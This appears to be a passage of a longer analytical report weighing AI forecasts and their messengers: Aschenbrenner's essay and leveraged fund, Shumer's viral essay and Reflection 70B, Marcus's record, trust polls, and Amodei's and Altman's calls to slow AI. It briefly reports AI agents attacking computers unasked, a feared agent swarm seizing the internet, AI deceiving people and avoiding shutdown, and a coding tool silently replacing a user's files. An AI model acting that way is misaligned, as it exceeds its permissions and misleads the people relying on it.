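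In 2023 he joined Superalignment, the OpenAI safety team that Leike helped to lead. OpenAI fired him about a year later, saying he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, which he calls normal practice at OpenAI. He thinks the real reason was a memo in which he called the company's defences against foreign spies "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal. As with the three researchers it fired in 2026, an outsider would need to see the document and know how OpenAI treated other people who shared similar ones to judge the dispute.

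Aschenbrenner (2024) says on the opening page of *Situational Awareness* that the essay draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". By his own description, it is mostly not first-hand testimony, though many readers took it as an insider's account. An AI governance expert told Sharon Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories and packaged it very well. If so, hearing the same argument from a laboratory researcher adds little support for it. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher who praises the essay in Goldman's article, is a friend and former roommate of Aschenbrenner, who thanks him in the essay for "formative discussions".

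The essay spread far beyond the usual readers of AI forecasts. Ivanka Trump praised it, and on 30 September 2024 Aschenbrenner discussed it with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson at a seminar announced in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). A week earlier, his fund had first filed with the US financial regulator. *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a summary of the fund's filings, dates the first sale to investors to 1 November 2024. The first backers included Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By March 2026 the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors.

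Each step made the next one easier for Aschenbrenner, and none required anyone to check his forecast. The Future Fund gave him a place among the people who financed AI safety, his year at OpenAI made his essay sound like inside knowledge, and the essay attracted investors whose names then made the forecast more respectable.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner sets out his method in the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. He measures AI progress in "effective compute", which is the amount of computing used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computing, effective compute has gone up tenfold. Because the two factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add:

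| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | Expected in the next four years |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing | 3.5–4 | 2 "very likely", 3 "plausible" |
| Better methods | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |

A third kind of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", doesn't fit on this scale. It lets a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step, using a computer or remembering earlier work. He thinks these gains are roughly similar in size.

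Aschenbrenner argues that the earlier jump took models from the level of a preschool child to a clever high-school student, so another jump of the same size should take them to the level of an expert who can work alone for weeks. He concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible".

Aschenbrenner's total of five orders of magnitude in four years is slightly generous. He puts the long-run trend at half an order of magnitude a year for computing and another half for methods, which adds up to four, or a tenth of his total. To get five, he needs either the bigger training cluster that he called only plausible or a start in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training.

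Aschenbrenner's step from computing power to a comparison with schoolchildren is much weaker, and he admits that the comparison is "highly imperfect". Nobody has a scale that places GPT-4 at the level of a high-school student and a scientist at the next point up, so he could be right about the computing and still wrong about the abilities it will produce. Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner himself saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall as companies ran out of text to train on.

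His definition of AGI also changes. In one place it is AI that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and in another it is AI that can automate basically every remote job. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" but gives no probability. The phrase could mean 20% or 70%, so if 2027 passes without AGI, readers won't be able to tell how wrong he was.

### His forecasts in late 2026

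Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) turned the essay into a numbered list of predictions within weeks. The predictions cover very different subjects, and Aschenbrenner's record varies by subject.

| Subject | Forecast in June 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI masters GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, within a generation or two of models | Right |
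| Capability | Models "outpace college graduates" by 2025 or 2026 | Too vague to score |
| Capability | AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Not yet due |
| Spending | World AI investment doubles every year, from about $150 billion in 2024 | About right for 2025 |
| Spending | A large technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Growth in AI revenue was behind schedule at the end of 2025 |
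| Spending | Electric power becomes the tightest constraint | Largely right |
| Spending | The largest training cluster costs over $1 trillion and draws 100 gigawatts by about 2030 | Far above the trend |
| Security | Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China within 12 to 24 months | Impossible to score publicly |
| Security | The US government has some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |

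When he wrote, the best model scored about 60% on GPQA and specialists with doctorates scored about 80%. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checked his claims in May 2026, gives 88.4% for GPT-5 and 94.3% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. He predicted this well, but passing an exam is much easier than doing a researcher's job. The best model's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026, and it would have to double about every four months to reach a 40-hour week by the end of 2027. The simplest curve in *AI 2027* assumed roughly this pace, so his date isn't absurd, though he was predicting that models would handle projects of several weeks and a wider range of work.

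His spending forecasts in the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* were bold in 2024 and have mostly been accurate. They implied about $300 billion of AI investment in 2025, and the four largest American cloud companies planned about $320 billion of capital spending that year, not all of it for AI. Revenue grew more slowly than he forecast. His extrapolation started at $10 billion a year in early 2025 and doubled every six months, which would give about $40 billion by the end of the year, but the leading AI company had reached only about $20 billion by then. This comparison is rough because he was writing about companies such as Google and Microsoft.

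His forecast for the end of the decade looks much further off. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if the trend continues, the leading system in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, which is at most a fifth of the cost and less than a tenth of the power he forecast. But Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* uses newer data to estimate that a data centre of the size he expected around 2028 could train a model about ten times as large as he thought. He may therefore have overestimated the electricity by more than the computing.

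In his chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner predicted a leak, which is hard to check because a competent spy would conceal it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a very capable model in January 2025, but that doesn't settle the question, because its engineers could have used stolen methods, published ones or their own. His claim that security at AI companies was poor is easier to check, and his year at OpenAI gave him some first-hand knowledge of it. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* later agreed that AI companies were a long way from keeping out a determined state, but it cites Aschenbrenner, so it isn't fully independent support.

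### How the fund rose and fell

The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. By early 2026 it was betting heavily on electricity and computing capacity, through companies such as the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy and former Bitcoin miners that owned large data centres, according to Sharon Goldman's *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (2026). The figures for 2026 are extraordinary:

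| Period | Reported return |
|---|---|
| January to June 2026 | +439% |
| July 2026 | −67% |
| July to September 2026 | −65% |
| January to September 2026 | +88.5% |

IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) reports that £100 invested in the fund at the start of the year grew to £539 by the end of June and then shrank to about £189. Someone who invested £100 at the end of June, when the fund's reputation was highest, had £35 left three months later.

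In July, investors worried that companies were spending too much on AI for too little return, and shares in memory-chip makers fell by about 30%. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) relays The Wall Street Journal's account. Rival traders worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and bet against it, banks demanded more collateral, and his sales to raise cash pushed prices down further. Before the market opened on 30 July, Ken Griffin's investment firm Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares for over 10% less than their market value. About $10 billion remained, including a stake in Anthropic. In a letter seen by Reuters (Sen and Saini, 2026), Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run and said he had removed all the fund's borrowing.

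Reports of the fund's peak size differ because they use different measures. Financial Express (2026) puts the firm's assets under management at over $20 billion and its portfolio at over $45 billion. The larger figure presumably includes shares bought with borrowed money, but Roytburg calls it "capital", which suggests it all belonged to investors. If a 67% fall left $10 billion, and nobody added or withdrew money, investors had about $30 billion before the fall, which doesn't fit either figure well.

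Leverage, or investing with borrowed money, explains why the rise and the fall were both so fast. Suppose a fund has $100 of its investors' money, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. Its holdings are then four times its capital.

| Change in the shares | Value of holdings | Capital after deducting the $300 debt | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | $480 | $180 | +80% |
| −20% | $320 | $20 | −80% |
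| −25% | $300 | $0 | −100% |

After the 20% fall, the fund owes $300 against $320 of shares, so its holdings are now sixteen times its capital. To get back to four times, it must sell $240 of shares while prices are low. If it had to accept 10% less than the market price, it would lose another $24, more than its remaining $20 of capital. Aschenbrenner's fund survived a discount of that size, so its position can't have been quite as bad. Its leverage was reportedly three to four times, and its private stakes may have helped.

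### Do the returns test the AGI forecast?

The figures in the leverage table don't depend on what AI can do. An investor who held the same shares without borrowing would have lost 20% in a 20% fall, and could have waited for prices to recover. Financial Express reports that South Korea's main share index jumped nearly 18% on the day after the Citadel sale, led by some of the stocks that had just collapsed. Two people with the same opinion about AGI could therefore have had very different results in July, depending on how much they had borrowed.

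The fund's gains are no better as a test. Its holdings were mostly a bet that companies would keep spending on chips, power stations and data centres, so the gains give some support to his forecast of that spending. But companies could spend vast sums on AI that never matches people, and their suppliers' shareholders would still do well for years. Some bets also had little to do with AI progress. In early 2025 the fund held options on Intel shares, which later rose after the US government and Nvidia invested in the company.

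The fund also didn't always bet on rising prices. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) values the fund's disclosed holdings on 31 March 2026 at $13.68 billion, including $8.46 billion in put options on chip companies. These options gain value when the share price falls, and the filing counts them at the value of the shares they cover, not the price of the options. The puts may have been insurance for other holdings, but without seeing the rest of the portfolio, outsiders can't tell how much of the 439% came from being right about AI.

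Suppose AI shares had a 50% chance of soaring in early 2026 if AGI was going to arrive by the end of 2027, and a 35% chance if it wasn't. The boom would then raise a reader's estimate of AGI by that date from 10% to 14%. If a crash after such a boom had a 30% chance if AGI was going to arrive by then and a 40% chance if it wasn't, the July crash would lower the estimate to about 11%. These are guesses, but it is hard to think of reasonable ones that would change the estimate much in either direction.

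Aschenbrenner seems to have drawn a lesson about risk rather than about AGI. In his November 2026 letter, he told investors that many of the fund's predictions had come true, "and yet we also learned how wrong we could be", as Namrata Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3*. In the same letter, he predicts "a civilization of alien geniuses" in 2028 unless governments ban AI, according to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*. In 2024 he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, so the losses haven't pushed his dates back.

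### What the backers were endorsing

The Collisons, Friedman and Gross know a lot about technology companies, so their support shows that well-informed people took Aschenbrenner seriously. But it doesn't amount to four independent assessments, because the Collisons are brothers, Friedman and Gross invest together, and Aschenbrenner had already written for a magazine funded by the Collisons' company, Stripe.

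People can also invest in a forecast without believing it. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if other investors suddenly expected AGI, "you could maybe make 100x". Suppose an investor thinks there is a 2% chance of multiplying her money by 100 and a 98% chance of losing it all. On average she doubles her money, so she may well invest a small part of her fortune while thinking that Aschenbrenner is almost certainly wrong. Her investment shows that she thinks the bet is worth its price, but a reader wants to know whether the forecast is likely to come true.

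Investors have also backed the opposite forecast by funding LeCun's company. The two forecasts can't both be right, even if both groups of investors are behaving sensibly.

Some of Aschenbrenner's admirers have a financial interest in his success. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor who compared him to the few people who foresaw the 2008 mortgage crisis, had put his own money into Aschenbrenner's fund and advises it. Duncan added, however, that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong".

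### Money at stake, and money to be made

Aschenbrenner's investment in his own fund can count for him or against him. A spokesperson told Sharon Goldman that he had put almost all of his net worth into it, and Douglas describes this as "putting my money where my mouth is". The investment is a costly signal, because someone who privately thought AI was overrated would be unlikely to risk his savings on it. If the spokesperson was right, Aschenbrenner lost about two-thirds of his stake in July.

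His stake is good evidence that he expected AI shares to rise. It is less clear evidence that he expects AGI by 2027, since someone who expected only a long investment boom could have bought the same shares. Managing a fund also limits how much he can lose, because hedge-fund managers commonly keep about 20% of the profits on other people's money and don't repay losses. On those terms, a 50% gain on $1 billion would earn the firm $100 million, probably far more than he had to lose when he started in his early twenties.

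The case against him is that he profits when other people believe him. The return he spoke of, 100 times one's money, depended on other investors coming to expect AGI, which could happen even if AGI never arrived. He has enough influence for this to matter. When DeepSeek's model caused a panic in AI shares in January 2025, a large technology fund reportedly held off selling after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." Short sellers have the opposite interest because they profit when shares fall, so the same caution applies when one of them calls AGI a fantasy.

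The conflict of interest applies much more to his recent statements than to the essay, which he published five months before taking investors' money. Some former colleagues suspected that he was already planning the fund while at OpenAI, so the essay isn't entirely free of the conflict. But his letter of November 2026 is a sales document, in which he told investors that their potential returns were the highest in the fund's lifetime. He also called Anthropic "shockingly cheap" while holding its shares and saying that he might sell some. In his more optimistic scenario, Anthropic's revenue reaches a rate of $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, while analysts expected $130 billion for the whole year. A growing company's annual total is always lower than its year-end rate, but that can hardly explain a ninefold gap.

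Some AI safety researchers object that Aschenbrenner has sold out. He wrote in 2024 that failing to control superintelligence could easily be catastrophic, and he now raises money from people who hope superintelligence will make them rich. One former OpenAI researcher told Sharon Goldman that Aschenbrenner either had stopped worrying about that risk or was arguably being disingenuous. He could also believe that AGI is coming whatever he does, and that wealth will give him influence over how it arrives. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that by describing AI as a struggle between nations, he makes such a struggle more likely. If governments start a race partly because officials read his essay, the race will be weaker evidence that he foresaw it.

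### What he could disclose

US law already requires large funds to publish some of their holdings each quarter, but the filings can appear 45 days after the quarter ends and leave out borrowing, short sales and most foreign shares. On 24 July 2026, according to Protos, Aschenbrenner told investors that the fall in AI shares had created attractive buying opportunities. Six days later he sold most of his AI shares. An outsider who heard his advice couldn't know how much he had borrowed, and so how soon he might be forced to sell. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) describes the same difficulty in November, when a new filing showed that he had returned to AI shares by the end of September. Those shares fell sharply in October, but the filing couldn't show whether he still owned them.

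Aschenbrenner has a good reason not to publish every trade immediately, because rivals used what they knew of his holdings against him in July. He could still attach a short statement to each public forecast, saying whether he holds shares in the companies he mentions, whether he plans to sell, roughly how much the fund has borrowed and how it pays him. He should also tell readers about personal ties to companies he discusses, including Anthropic. At the end of July he was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, while Anthropic was his fund's largest private holding. Neither Roytburg nor Sharon Goldman alleges that she gave him confidential information.

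Aschenbrenner would most help people judge his AGI forecast, rather than his fund, by publishing what his essay lacked: a fixed definition of AGI and a probability. He could also say what he would expect to see by the middle of 2027 if he is right. This would reveal nothing about his trades, and it would let people score the forecast even in a year when the fund did very well or very badly.

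## Matt Shumer's viral essay, and whom the public trusts

Aschenbrenner's essay took months to reach investors and officials, while Matt Shumer's reached far more people in two days. Shumer invests in AI companies and is the co-founder and chief executive of OthersideAI, a start-up that makes the writing assistant HyperWrite. He posted "Something Big Is Happening" on X on Tuesday 10 February 2026. By Thursday morning it had 73 million views by X's count, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), which called X's metrics "not-always-reliable". The Free Press' *Are We at an AI Precipice?* later put the figure above 80 million.

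SmarterX's *An AI Insider's Warning Reached 72+ Million* wrongly equated 72 million views with more than a third of the platform's users. A view is counted whenever the post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read all 5,000 or so words, and one person can account for several views.

### What Shumer said he had seen

In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shortened version of his essay that Fortune published, Shumer (2026) compares the moment to February 2020, just before covid changed everyone's life. He says he is no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He tells the AI in plain English what app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product, "done better than I would have done it myself". He says the AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, then opens the app, clicks through it and fixes faults, and that when he tests the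 result, "it's usually perfect".

He concludes from this that lawyers, accountants, doctors and writers are next. He repeats Dario Amodei's prediction that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He tells readers to pay $20 a month for the best model, spend an hour a day using it, build up savings, and follow him on X for advice on which model to choose.

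Nearly all the evidence comes from Shumer's own working week, plus a conversation with the managing partner of a large law firm. He doesn't name an app, show any code or say how many attempts failed. "We're not making predictions," he writes. "We're telling you what already occurred in our own jobs." That is true of his first-hand account of programming, but his claims about law and medicine are forecasts.

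Shumer presents himself as an insider. "I live in this world," he writes, and SmarterX called him an "AI insider" in a headline. But he also admits that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future, and that he has almost no influence over it. He has never worked at one of those companies. As their customer, he can judge how well their products write software, but not what they will release next. MacKenzie's certainty trough predicts that heavy users like him will be the most confident.

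TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) reports that Shumer backs AI infrastructure start-ups such as Etched, which gives him a conflict of interest like Aschenbrenner's. But AI progress could also hurt his own company, which sells a writing assistant and could face more competition if anybody can have an app built by describing it.

Shumer's essay told readers "I know this is real". After it spread, he wrote that he hadn't meant to scare people. He thought they had a right to know "even if there's a small chance" that events went as he expected, according to Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*. That is a good reason to publish a warning, but it makes the warning weaker evidence, because someone who warns about small chances will often warn of things that don't happen.

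### Reflection 70B

Shumer had made a spectacular claim about AI before. On 5 September 2024 he released Reflection 70B, which he described as a variant of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, and called it "the world's top open-source model". He published test scores to support the claim and credited a technique named Reflection Tuning, which was supposed to let the model check and correct its answers before the user saw them. VentureBeat (2024) interviewed him and attributed the scores to him, because it lacked the time and resources to run its own tests.

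Over the next few days, other people couldn't reproduce the model's scores. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation, got significantly lower ones. Some users found responses suggesting that Reflection was a thin wrapper around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and promised to correct it. Critics also noticed that he had invested in Glaive, the start-up whose data he said he had used for training. He had disclosed the stake before, but not when he released the model. One X user accused him of fraud.

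On 10 September Shumer apologised, saying he "got ahead of himself", but couldn't explain the gap. Sahil Chaudhary, Glaive's founder, admitted that he had been unable to reproduce the scores he had given Shumer. In October he published a longer account, attributing some of the inflated scores to a bug in the testing code. Nobody has proved fraud. If Chaudhary's account is right, Shumer was careless rather than fraudulent when he announced a world-leading result without properly checking the scores from a company he partly owned.

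Shumer's record matters most for the 2026 essay's claim that "It's usually perfect," which is again a report of superb performance with no test that anyone else can repeat. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that the new tools really are that good. A careful tester might say so with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, which would raise the reader's estimate to 67%. Someone who tends to make claims prematurely might say so with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, which would raise it to only 35%. Shumer's record removes most of the increase his report would otherwise have produced, but it isn't a reason to go below 25%.

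Readers also had much less need to take Shumer's word in 2026. The Reflection scores were for his own model, and outsiders spent a weekend struggling to get a working copy, whereas the essay described other companies' products, which any reader could try for $20.

### What the critics attacked

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype". Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, accepted that AI had become very capable but called Shumer's tone and most of his conclusions irresponsible. Their points had different targets:

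| Target | Marcus | Chilson and Frazier |
|---|---|---|
| The argument | Shumer gives no data, ignores errors and leaves out studies that don't suit him | Shumer says a few people are shaping the future, yet shows that anyone can build an app |
| The tone | It reads like an old direct-marketing campaign | A comparison with covid was bound to frighten people |
| The author | He exaggerated about an earlier model and "likes to sell big" | He must have known that his opening would cause fear |

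Only the first row bears directly on whether Shumer is right, and Marcus's points there are strong. He notes that Shumer cited METR's time horizons without saying that the usual standard is success half the time. The horizon for 80% success was still only 1.5 hours in April 2026, well short of the four hours Shumer left his computer. Marcus also quotes Kelsey Piper, the journalist who revealed OpenAI's exit agreements. She found Anthropic's programming tool brilliant on some days, but it once deleted her carefully chosen recordings of English sounds and replaced them with subtly wrong ones.

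Marcus's best evidence is METR's trial, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed they had worked faster. The trial shows that people misjudge how much AI helps them, and Shumer's essay relies almost entirely on his own judgement of how much it helps him. Because the trial used tools from early 2025, it can't show that the 2026 tools slow anyone down.

Marcus grants that AI coding had changed. A programmer friend told him that a person could now describe a program, leave the AI to write it and "sometimes!" get the right answer. The friend thought this made the tools more dangerous, because people stop checking a system that usually looks right.

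Chilson and Frazier's charge of contradiction is weaker. Someone can decide what app to build and still have no say in how powerful the next model is or when a company releases it. Chilson and Frazier also list people AI has helped, such as a father who used Google's Gemini to learn about his son's life-threatening illness. Shumer would agree that AI is useful, and their examples are not evidence of how many jobs will survive it.

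These three writers all criticize Shumer's essay, but they reject different parts of it. Chilson and Frazier call AI "a genius coder in the pocket of anyone with a smartphone", a view much closer to Shumer's than to Marcus's. They too have a cause to promote. Both hold posts at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that champions new technology. In their article they call for laws to protect people's use of AI from government restrictions, and such laws are harder to pass when voters are frightened.

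### Marcus's own record

Marcus studied cognitive science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and later co-founded the robotics company Robust.AI. He is therefore better qualified than Shumer to discuss how language models fail, though he hasn't built a leading one. He sells books and newsletter subscriptions to readers who enjoy criticism of AI hype. He has also argued since the 1990s that neural networks need help from explicit rules and symbols, so the success of plain language models is awkward for him in the same way as for LeCun.

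In March 2022 Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". ChatGPT appeared eight months later, and the systems have improved enormously since. Marcus can reply that companies made this progress partly by adding tools and reasoning steps, not just by making the networks bigger. But anyone who took the title at face value would have been badly surprised. Marcus also liked to publish questions that language models got wrong, and Scott Alexander pointed out in 2022 that newer models could answer many of them.

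Marcus has done better with short-term forecasts. On 1 January 2025 he predicted that there would be no AGI that year and that companies would endlessly hype AI agents, which would remain unreliable outside narrow uses. He was broadly right, but predictions that nothing spectacular will happen within a year usually come true, so we would need many such predictions to tell a skilled sceptic from someone who is sceptical by reflex.

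A bet Marcus made in December 2024 will be more informative. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, bet him that by the end of 2027 AI would manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks. One is writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, which is close to what Shumer says he already gets. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. At those odds, Marcus's side is worth taking for anyone who thinks it has more than a 9% chance of winning. The bet is therefore good evidence of Brundage's confidence but hardly any of Marcus's.

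### Shumer's claims by late 2026

Shumer's boldest testable claim is that if AI "even kind of works" on a task, it will almost certainly do the task "near perfectly" within six months. Those six months ended in August. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. If OpenAI's own agents needed that much help, Shumer's rule was wrong, and his account of walking away for four hours was not typical.

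Shumer was right about the pace. In May METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, about three times the figure for the best model in its January table. He was also right that AI had begun to help build its successors. According to Business Today's *If your job happens on a screen, AI is coming*, the full essay quoted OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.3-Codex "was instrumental in creating itself". Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The trend is real, although both companies were describing their own products and Shumer added no evidence by repeating OpenAI's claim.

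His warning about jobs looks much too urgent so far, at least to anyone who took the covid comparison literally. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) titled their latest study of American employment *No Widespread Displacement*, though the full title also mentions a gap for young workers. In the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19% below that of their peers. Amodei's prediction still has years to run, and Shumer allowed that the effects would take time to spread. But no outcome could disprove his claim that the capability for massive disruption "could be here by the end of this year".

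Even in programming, the field he knows best, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026). We would expect roughly this if AI writes code quickly but people still have to check and finish the work. So far the evidence favours Shumer on how fast the tools would improve and Marcus on how far to rely on them.

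### Whom Americans say they trust

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the margin of error as 2.2 percentage points. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% named AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would most trust for guidance on AI safety. University researchers came first, followed by international bodies, researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. AI companies and their leaders scored significantly lower, and one in five people trusted nobody.

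The Institute is a nonprofit that wants strict regulation, so a finding that the public trusts nonprofit researchers more than companies suits it. The question about trust seems fair, but the claim that better-informed people want tighter safeguards seems less reliable. The survey measured knowledge by asking what AI can already do, and the correct answers included that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe those two things will score higher and will also, understandably, be more worried.

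Other polls also find little trust in companies. The Institute cites a Pew study from April 2025 in which 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that experts who work at universities are much more likely than those in industry to share that doubt. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported that 82% of 1,001 voters said in July 2023 that they didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, though the poll's sponsor also favours caution. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) describes a survey in which 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to manage AI, 49% in the US military, and 44% in Microsoft, the most trusted technology company.

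When a poll ranks "university researchers" first, the public still has to decide which researcher to believe. Bengio and LeCun both hold university chairs, and they disagree about whether AI might kill everyone. People who trust science more aren't reliably more worried about AI, either. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and grouped them by how much authority they gave science as an institution. Among those who gave it the most, 75% supported AI research, compared with 50% of those who gave it the least. The second group was also slightly more likely to call AI very or extremely risky for society, by 53% to 48%. Some of the people most inclined to agree with scientists' warnings about AI may therefore be among the least inclined to trust scientists.

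### Does the messenger change minds?

People's answers about whom they trust may not match what persuades them. Researchers can test this by giving everyone the same message and varying only the name attached to it. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles credited to different sources. They attributed one, about whether an atomic submarine was feasible, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed many more opinions at first, but four weeks later the difference had largely disappeared. The students seemed to remember the claim better than who had made it. Later experiments found this delayed effect only under certain conditions, such as when people learn about the source after reading the message.

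Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on AI risk, though one would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could take one warning and one reassurance, attribute each at random to a university scientist, a former employee, a chief executive, a start-up founder or nobody, and measure readers' opinions immediately and a month later.

The nearest evidence comes from a talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares 89 audience members' answers before and after the talk. The median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean rose by much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people didn't change their estimates, while 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Among the 15 who had heard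 little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

The study can't separate the effect of Soares's reputation from the effects of his arguments, the moderator's questions and the Harvard setting, because everyone attended the same talk. There was no comparison group, and people who have just heard a talk about extinction may feel some pressure to report more worry. Soares also co-wrote the study. Its likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 favours an overall upward shift in the audience over shifts in either direction being equally likely, but it isn't evidence that the audience was right to shift.

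### Reach without trust

Bryson Gillette found that Americans get their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. People who scored well on its knowledge test relied most on science communicators and traditional news, while everyone else relied most on social media. People who say they trust university researchers may therefore rarely hear from them, except in posts that others share.

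Shumer belongs to none of the groups the public says it trusts most. He is a company executive, and executives ranked well down the list. His essay spread because he wrote for people outside the industry. According to TBPN Digest, he wanted to explain AI to his parents and couldn't find anything both accurate and easy to follow. Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, similarly complained that nobody in AI "speaks normie". The timing also helped, since the essay appeared during a sell-off in software and finance shares (Bloomberg Opinion, 2026). Neither the plain writing nor the timing makes the essay's claims more likely to be true.

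Once the essay was popular, other outlets gave Shumer more authority. Fortune republished it and television programs interviewed him, much as VentureBeat in 2024 had repeated the test scores he claimed for his model, Reflection 70B. Many people who saw the essay had probably never heard of that model. If they are like Hovland and Weiss's students, those who learned about it from critics a day later may now remember the essay's warning but have forgotten why they doubted it.

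## Company leaders who warn about their own products

Shumer wrote about other companies' products. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman run two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and in the autumn of 2026 both agreed that AI development needed to slow down. They know far more than Shumer about models the public hasn't seen, and they stand to gain or lose far more money depending on what people believe about AI.

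### What Amodei and Altman asked for

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

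Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets outsiders watch what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down.

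Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would let evaluators in too.

Both men went further on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block a model that became too dangerous for its safeguards, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January.

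Hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limiting how far AI exceeds human intelligence, because we may be unable to control something vastly beyond our understanding even if its values are good. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI wants to set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10.

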